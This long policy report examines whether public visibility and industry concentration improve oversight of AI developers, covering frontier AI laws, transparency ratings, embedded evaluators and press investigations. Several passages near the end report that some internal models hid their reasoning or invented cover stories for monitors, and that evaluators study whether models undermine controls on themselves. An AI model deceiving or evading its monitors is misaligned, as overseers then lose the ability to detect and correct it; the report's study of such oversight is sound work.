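*The Effect of Corporate Visibility on Social Responsibility*, by Li, Morris and Young, compared the number of newspaper articles about S&P 500 companies from 1994 to 2008 with the companies' social responsibility ratings. Larger companies had worse ratings among the least visible companies but better ratings among the most visible. Taken at face value, this means that the companies to worry about are large ones that few people are watching. An AI example might be Meituan, a large company that few people in Washington seem to watch.

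*How Do Companies Respond to Public Attention?*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, compares the environmental damage that more than 600 companies reported between 2008 and 2019 with outside estimates of the damage they caused. Companies that received more public attention were more selective in their reporting. They reported more environmental impacts, but the total value of the damage in those reports did not increase. The researchers call this "strategic fluffing". It could improve a company's social responsibility rating without any change in its conduct, and it would work just as well on AI transparency ratings that count disclosures without weighing their importance.

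A little public scrutiny may lead to more financial misreporting than none. *Public Scrutiny and Earnings Management*, by Wang, Choi and colleagues, builds on a 2020 finding by Samuels, Taylor and Verrecchia that misreporting first rises and then falls as scrutiny increases. When more investors are watching, a flattering profit figure raises the share price more, but a false one is also more likely to be discovered. At low levels of scrutiny, the temptation to misreport seems to outweigh the risk of being caught.

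If safety claims follow the same pattern as the accounting data, moderately well-known AI developers would be the most tempted to exaggerate, because they are known well enough for an exaggerated claim to win customers but not so well that anyone checks it. An industry of 30 such developers could therefore have more false claims than one of five famous developers. This is a guess based on accounting data. Safety claims are harder to check than profits, so AI developers may need to be much more famous than the companies in that data before the risk of being caught outweighs the temptation.

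### The facial-analysis audits

In February 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of AI software that named the companies it tested. They found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, had high error rates when guessing the gender of darker-skinned women from photographs.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos, a small private company.

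The next table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best. A dash means the first audit did not test the company.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5 |
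| Amazon | No | – | 31.4 |

Amazon was comparable in size to IBM and Microsoft but had the worst result of the five companies, so being named seems to have mattered more than size. Size still influenced which companies were named, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose them partly for their market share and influence.

The main weakness of this comparison is the lack of earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, marked by the two dashes. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether these companies were improving more slowly than the others or had started from a worse position. The sample of five companies is also tiny. Even for the three named companies, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from publicity, because Buolamwini and Gebru had sent them the results privately in December 2017, and each company may also have worried that its competitors would fix the problem first.

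Later tests suggest that the improvements were narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on different tasks, including checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* reported on a University of Maryland study of software that finds faces in images. Microsoft was still selling a biased product of this kind after almost closing the gap that *Gender Shades* measured in a related one.

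The repairs also caused new problems. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but the people pictured had never agreed to be in a facial-recognition dataset.

Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, reviewed the documentation for Amazon's, Google's and Megvii's products against 19 recommended practices. Google had removed gender labels from its product, but Amazon and Megvii still disclosed too little about their training data. They did not measure error rates, so their review can't show whether the earlier improvements lasted. But Megvii had sharply reduced its errors in 2018 and still disclosed too little eight years later, so a company can fix a fault that outsiders measured without becoming much more open.

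### Listed companies and recorded violations

Much of this research covers only companies listed on a stock exchange. Heese and colleagues left out privately owned companies, which accounted for about 31% of the penalties in their source data. Listed companies have to publish accounts, so outsiders start with more information about them than about a private AI start-up. Publicity might change a start-up's behaviour more, because there is more left to reveal, or less, because its managers have no daily share price to protect.

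Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of conduct because they rise both when companies behave worse and when inspectors look harder. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in OSHA inspections after newspapers closed, which makes it more likely that the extra violations reflect worse behaviour. The extra lawsuits against new members of the S&P 500 are harder to interpret, because those companies may have done more harm or more potential plaintiffs may have heard of them. Injuries and toxic releases measure harm more directly, but most of the results above don't cover either.

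None of these researchers varied the number of companies in an industry. A newspaper closure reduces the total scrutiny in a town rather than spreading it across more companies. Changes in the S&P 500 are closer to a test of a break-up, because the index's membership is roughly fixed and a company usually has to leave when another joins. If the companies that left lost as much attention as those that joined gained, this would suggest that watchdogs have a fixed amount of attention to give. But Bennett and colleagues studied only the companies that joined, because so many of those that left had been taken over and dropped out of the data.

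## Which developers AI laws cover

An AI safety law has to define which companies must obey it, so these laws show which companies legislators chose to scrutinize. The four main laws all use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the three American ones also use revenue. None of them mentions reputation. Lawyers call these cutoffs coverage thresholds, because a law's duties apply only above them.

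### California's two tests

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, large or not, has to:

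- publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
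- let its safety staff report such dangers to the authorities without retaliation.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

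Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue is not classed as large. It must still report an incident within 15 days, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

In the law's opening findings, California's legislature said it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

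### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's two tests. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315 became law in July 2026 and was the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers.

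The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities or its number of users.

The table shows the fullest duties under each law.

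| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments | 15 days | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, plus registration with the state | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027 |
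| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks | Without undue delay | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The state laws differ in smaller ways too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who complained, although the article presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California's law.

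The penalties differ more. In Basu and Dixit's burger model, a large company was easy to police because it stood to lose the profit from all its outlets at once. The European fine works a little like this because it can grow with the company, so one with turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. The American states' laws single out the companies with the most to lose, but their fines don't grow with the company and put very little at risk. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

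The EU also regulates much smaller developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model, however small, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

### Who is covered at the end of 2026

None of these laws names any companies, so for now outsiders must work out which developers are covered. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but those developers don't have to file until January 2027.

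OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all meet the revenue test, in some cases with help from the rule on affiliates, which counts all of Google's revenue towards Google DeepMind's total. Training compute is harder to establish, because leading developers no longer disclose the parameter counts and dataset sizes that outsiders would need to calculate it. But all five own so much computing power that they are almost certainly large frontier developers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. SpaceXAI, which has the least computing power of the five, had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

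A company with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to do the same training run. The compute test therefore excludes most small companies regardless of their revenue.

It is harder to tell whether the laws cover Chinese developers. DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to roughly estimate its training compute. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, although V3 was among the best models in the world at the time. DeepSeek's later models may have used far more. Alibaba and Meituan easily pass the revenue test, but the parameter count Meituan announced isn't enough to tell whether its model passed 10^26 FLOP,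 since compute also depends on how many parameters are active at once and how much data the company used. Moonshot AI ranks highly but could fall short on revenue, compute or both.

New York's law applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, including models from foreign developers. However, collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

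Several kinds of company fall outside the American laws altogether or have lighter duties:

- Application makers such as Perplexity are outside as long as they build on other companies' models.
- Fine-tuners seem to be outside too, even if they start from a very powerful open-weight model, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used.
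- A start-up that trains its own models, such as Thinking Machines, would enter the lighter tier if one of them passed 10^26 FLOP, and would stay there until its revenue passed $500 million.
- New York exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

A law can therefore cover a little-known developer and leave out a well-known one. Perplexity is much better known in the United States than Meituan, but Meituan is more likely to be a large frontier developer.

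### What the laws have produced so far

The published frameworks are the most visible result of SB 53, but the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not always consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made the documents compulsory and made it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own. Anyone can compare a company's framework with what it later does and allege a breach, although only the attorney general can sue. However, because the company writes the framework, a cautious lawyer will prefer promises that are hard to break.

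California exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from its public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027, and it will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Until then, the public has no official count, and a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of how many developers have reported. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

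Concentration may make this secrecy a little less effective. Journalists have a reasonable chance of guessing which company filed a report if only five could have, but not if fifty could have. Even if they guess correctly, they still have only the details in an anonymous summary.

New York's new AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the AI office has opened registration for large frontier developers, which must sign up by 1 January (EconoTimes (2026), *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports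 over a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then have access to the reports, but the public still would not see them.

The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines. But it may lack the capacity to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

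The AI Office has also opened a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. These could be more useful in a fragmented field, where more companies know something about one another's products.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) considers how legislators should choose a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53. The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends starting from the outcome that a policy is meant to achieve. Possible measures include compute and the number of users. The report also says the state should be able to update a threshold's value and replace the measure if it stops working.

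Which companies a law covers depends on what its threshold measures. A threshold based on the number of users would mostly cover well-known companies and would suit a law about harm to consumers, but it would do little about a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using any property of a model to decide which developers a law covers. Their sample law would instead cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI to banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions rarely make it riskier, so regulating one product at a time makes more sense for drugs than for AI.

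Some risks from AI development don't come from any particular model, so a rule about the properties of models wouldn't cover them. For example, a developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

They also argue that legislators can track companies more easily than models. The list of firms that spend billions on AI changes slowly, while the technical features of the best models can change within months. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups, which reduces the pressure towards further concentration.

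SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. A company comes under the law by training one large enough model, but many of its duties then apply to the whole company, including its internal governance and its protection of unreleased models. The law's revenue test is a weaker version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would count as large under their proposal, but in California it would have only the lighter duties and face no fines.

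### Objections to coverage thresholds

When a law applies only above a threshold, companies may arrange their affairs to stay just under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this with compute, partly because there are so many ways to count it. For instance, developers often restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts and whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. A company just over the threshold has good reason to count in whichever way puts it below.

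Developers are probably less tempted to stay below the revenue threshold, since no sensible company would turn away customers to avoid a publishing duty and a $1 million fine. The delay seems more worrying, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, and it could do a great deal before then.

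Small models with dangerous abilities are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. It was much smaller than o1 and almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP, but it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A developer could also run hundreds of small models as a team, and the law would still measure each one separately. Specialised models may also not be covered, because SB 53 applies only to models trained on broad data for general use. A system built purely to design proteins could fall outside the law whatever its size.

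Legislators could try to write laws that cover developers whose models have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, at a time when the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Models such as o1 improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and the computing power they use to do so doesn't count as training. Better methods also reduce the training compute that a given ability requires. If that amount falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^26 next year and 10^26 the year after. Soon after that, a company could build an equally capable model without becoming a frontier developer.

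The same threshold can also cover too many companies. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that critics expected it to cover far more than frontier models as computing power became cheaper. If that happens under SB 53, the law will rely mainly on its revenue test to single out the leading companies. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

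### How the same laws would work in a fragmented field

Someone who thinks concentration helps oversight could cite these laws as evidence. Legislators in three states wrote rules that apply in full to perhaps five or ten companies, and they could hardly have done so if the frontier had a hundred. The laws would certainly work badly in such an industry, because a developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. Ten developers with revenue of $5 billion each would all qualify, but if a hundred developers shared the same $50 billion equally, each would have exactly $500 million and none would qualify. Even if they all trained models above 10^26 FLOP, none would have to publish a safety framework and none could be fined under these laws.

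But legislators chose these numbers in 2025 for an industry that was already concentrated. With a hundred developers at the frontier, they would probably have chosen others, because the $500 million threshold was meant to spare companies behind the frontier, not those at it.

Legislators also often regulate fragmented industries. Federal licensing covered the thousands of trucking firms that Stigler described, and workplace-safety law covers far more employers. In AI, the EU already places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. In 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans from developers, distributors and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending, exempting only small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise the bill as so broad that even posting a job advertisement on social media might have required an impact assessment. They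 may be right that it was bad policy, but it is hard to argue that Texan legislators needed a few famous companies as targets before they would propose regulation.

A law is easier to target when there are few companies, and probably easier to enforce. Under the RAISE Act's usual schedule, each large developer that assesses the risks of using its own models sends New York's office four summaries a year. Five such developers would send 20 summaries, and fifty would send 200. The office made its first full-time hire in September, so it could review 20 summaries carefully but not 200.

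New York and Illinois charge their costs to the developers they supervise, so in principle their budgets can grow with the work, as in Marette's model of safety inspections. This is a partial answer, because only large frontier developers pay. If the industry broke up into companies below the threshold, the states would lose both the fees and the power to fine them.

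## Press coverage, public ratings and outside evaluators

A law applies to every company above its threshold, but journalists, ratings groups and outside evaluators choose which companies to examine. If fame attracts scrutiny in AI, they should examine the best-known companies more. Guo and colleagues found that newspapers cover the largest companies more in the economy as a whole, but how newspapers divide their attention among AI developers is hard to measure.

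### Counts of AI news

CARMA, a firm that measures publicity for corporate clients, analysed 6,006 articles that 500 leading news outlets published in the first half of 2026 (Sanchis, 2026, *Perceptions of AI*). OpenAI received 21% of the coverage of companies, Anthropic 17% and Google 16%. Microsoft and Nvidia had 9% each, Amazon and xAI 6% each, and Meta 4%. Moonshot AI has strong models but was not among the 15 companies listed.

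The 15 companies' shares add up to exactly 100%, so CARMA seems to have left out every other company. Its figures are enough to rank famous companies, but they can't show how much coverage lesser-known companies get or whether famous companies increase the total amount of AI news. CARMA analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and 6,006 from half of 2026, which is about 1,000 a month in both years. It probably chose the sample size in advance, in which case it would have analysed the same number of articles even if AI coverage had doubled.

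The figures suggest that attention can move quickly. In CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which covers 2025, OpenAI had 22% of the coverage and Anthropic 4%. Sanchis attributes Anthropic's rise to its clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Anthropic was also growing fast, so those clashes may not fully explain the rise.

Academic counts are less helpful. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that, for most outlets in its sample, 50% to 75% of articles published after ChatGPT's launch mentioned it. The sample included some articles about ChatGPT that never mentioned AI, which inflates the figure slightly. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found that over 65% of the most frequent words in 10,902 headlines concerned big technology companies and their affairs. But all of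 those headlines were about ChatGPT and AI, and the study counted words rather than companies.

None of these studies is a sound test of whether fame attracts scrutiny. A better test would choose AI companies without regard to fame and count only the articles that examined what each company had done.

That restriction matters because a lot of AI coverage is favourable, so OpenAI's 21% includes a good deal of free publicity. Sanchis classed 47% of the articles from early 2026 as positive and 28% as negative, although the negative share had more than doubled since 2025. About half of the commentators quoted in the coverage were company executives. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Research summarised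 in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* suggests that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value.

### Whether famous developers disclose more

Attention might still push companies to reveal more about themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information that a developer could publish, such as where it got its training data or how much energy it used. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

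The table sets these scores beside CARMA's news shares. A dash means that CARMA did not list the company.

| Company | Share of AI company news, first half of 2026 | Transparency score, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 21% | 35 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 46 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 17% | 41 |
| Amazon | 6% | 39 |
| xAI | 6% | 14 |
| Meta | 4% | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 32 |
| Alibaba | 2% | 26 |
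| IBM | – | 95 |
| Writer | – | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | – | 66 |
| Mistral | – | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |

The eight developers on CARMA's list averaged 33 points, and the other five averaged 53. If attention forced companies to disclose, one would expect the eight to score higher. But five companies is a small sample, and one of them, IBM, is well known even if its AI models get little press.

Other differences between the companies could explain the gap. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask for documentation before they buy. Scores also depend on effort. The index team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and only seven did. Those seven averaged 54, while the six companies for which the team gathered the information itself, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, averaged 25.

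The remaining ten companies received no score. Wan and colleagues did the extra work for the six because they considered some companies that had not submitted reports too important to leave out. A less important company could apparently avoid a public rating by not cooperating, so in this respect fame does increase scrutiny.

Five of the 13 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI. All five scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible, since ranking last brings embarrassing headlines and few people would switch chatbots because a company ranked first. If they are right, attention discourages extreme secrecy but doesn't produce much openness.

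xAI is an awkward case for this explanation. It is very well known and came joint last, but it is not one of the forum's members. Perhaps companies that already care about their reputation are more likely to join the forum, in which case fame alone would explain little. Meta and OpenAI are awkward too. In 2023 they had the two highest scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions, and in 2025 they had the two lowest.

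Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 partly because four low-scoring developers entered the index for the first time and the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from about 55 to about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

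The 2025 index omits Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Meituan, as well as application makers such as Perplexity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on safety instead of transparency. Its July 2025 ratings covered seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They left out Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot AI. Both sets of ratings cover some less visible frontier developers but almost none of the field's many smaller firms.

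### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access to a company's models and staff can reveal much more of what it has kept private than a rating based on published information can. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that several outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had tested early versions of its o3 model before release.

The company sets the terms of such tests. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's unedited written reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without its usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, which helps readers judge the findings, but they still can't know what the team might have removed.

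Evaluators gained much closer access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the most capable models they were using internally. METR stated that every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions was marked in the report.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and some of the evidence. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the evaluators' findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require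 them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules, under which the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The projects are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI agreed to let the group explain publicly how the company had limited its work.
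- Transluce has six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation by its models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept its promise. In September, Altman had pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made the same pledge. This suggests that a few famous rivals can push one another towards openness, at least in their promises.

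METR's work at Anthropic shows what this kind of access can add. In October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

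In another case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up the company's own research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. Brinsa objects that the public still received a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

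Evaluators can sometimes see material that companies redact from their public reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public had to rely on METR's judgement of what the missing passages meant.

None of the four companies in METR's pilot is small. A smaller developer could invite evaluators in on the same terms, but it would gain less publicity, and the evaluators would have less reason to accept. Evaluators are also scarce, which supports the argument for concentration. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI, so the same arrangement at 50 frontier developers would need 300 people.

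Open-weight models are a partial exception, since outsiders can study a finished model from Moonshot AI more freely than one from OpenAI. But outsiders still can't see a developer's unreleased models or how it uses them internally.

### Three investigations and their consequences

Reporters get no such access, but they have changed what some developers do. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign, although his equity made up most of his family's wealth.

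Altman replied that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Piper then obtained company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the equity back. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not take their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise.

This change in practice may have made later scrutiny easier. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for a right to warn people about AI risks. Heese and Leonelli found that publicity about unsafe workplaces prompted more tips from workers, and something similar may have happened here. But the agreement had worked for a time. The documents were 13 months old when Piper reported on them, even though OpenAI was already one of the most famous companies in the world.

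In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and said it had removed those passages before the story appeared, after Reuters asked about them. Later that month Meta said it would also train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

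Horwitz could quote the rules because Meta had written them down. A start-up with ten employees might have no such document, so a reporter would have to find the same fault by testing the chatbot. Written rules make large companies easier to investigate, but reporters would still have this advantage in a fragmented field if the developers were big enough to need such rules.

The third investigation is too recent to have had much effect. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put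 profits before safety.

A reporter could hardly find two dozen sources at a company with 30 employees. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) also gave the story an unusually wide audience by bringing it to readers of celebrity news on the same day. Such coverage would be hard to imagine for an unknown developer.

*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that four senators had called for action by the day after the original story. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in advanced AI development. In response to the story, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Both companies were describing decisions they had already made. The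 story therefore produced some disclosure and a lot of political attention, but no clear change in conduct in its first days.

OpenAI and Meta gave up little in the earlier changes. OpenAI withdrew a threat that it said it had never carried out, and Meta deleted passages that it could not defend in public. Keeping a finished model off the market could cost a company billions of dollars, so bad publicity alone is much less likely to make it do so.

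## Congressional hearings, senators' letters and regulators' inquiries

Members of Congress, attorneys general and regulators also choose which AI companies to examine, and some can force a company to answer. Since 2023 they have questioned OpenAI more than any other developer. The main exceptions are a few makers of companion chatbots, AI characters that act as a user's friend or partner.

### Requests and compulsory demands

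A letter from a legislator is only a request. A company that ignores it may get bad publicity, but it breaks no law. Any member of Congress can send one, including members of the minority party.

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. Congressional committees usually issue subpoenas through the chair or by a vote, so the majority party controls their use. State attorneys general can often issue them when investigating possible breaches of consumer law. A company can challenge a subpoena in court, but if it simply refuses to comply, a court can punish it.

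The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, can also order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. The results may take years to become public. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media companies to explain how they used personal data, and it published its report in September 2024.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI, shows that a compulsory demand can go much further than a letter. OpenAI must hand over every version of each relevant document, identify who destroyed any that no longer exist, and list any it withholds as privileged. It must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. Those employees could be valuable witnesses, but others may hesitate to complain if they expect their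 names to reach a state investigator.

### Hearings and letters to OpenAI

Altman's first Senate hearing, in May 2023, was fairly friendly. TechYes' *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI* describes how Blumenthal used an AI imitation of his voice to deliver an opening statement. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a new AI regulator, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, though they had to take his word for it.

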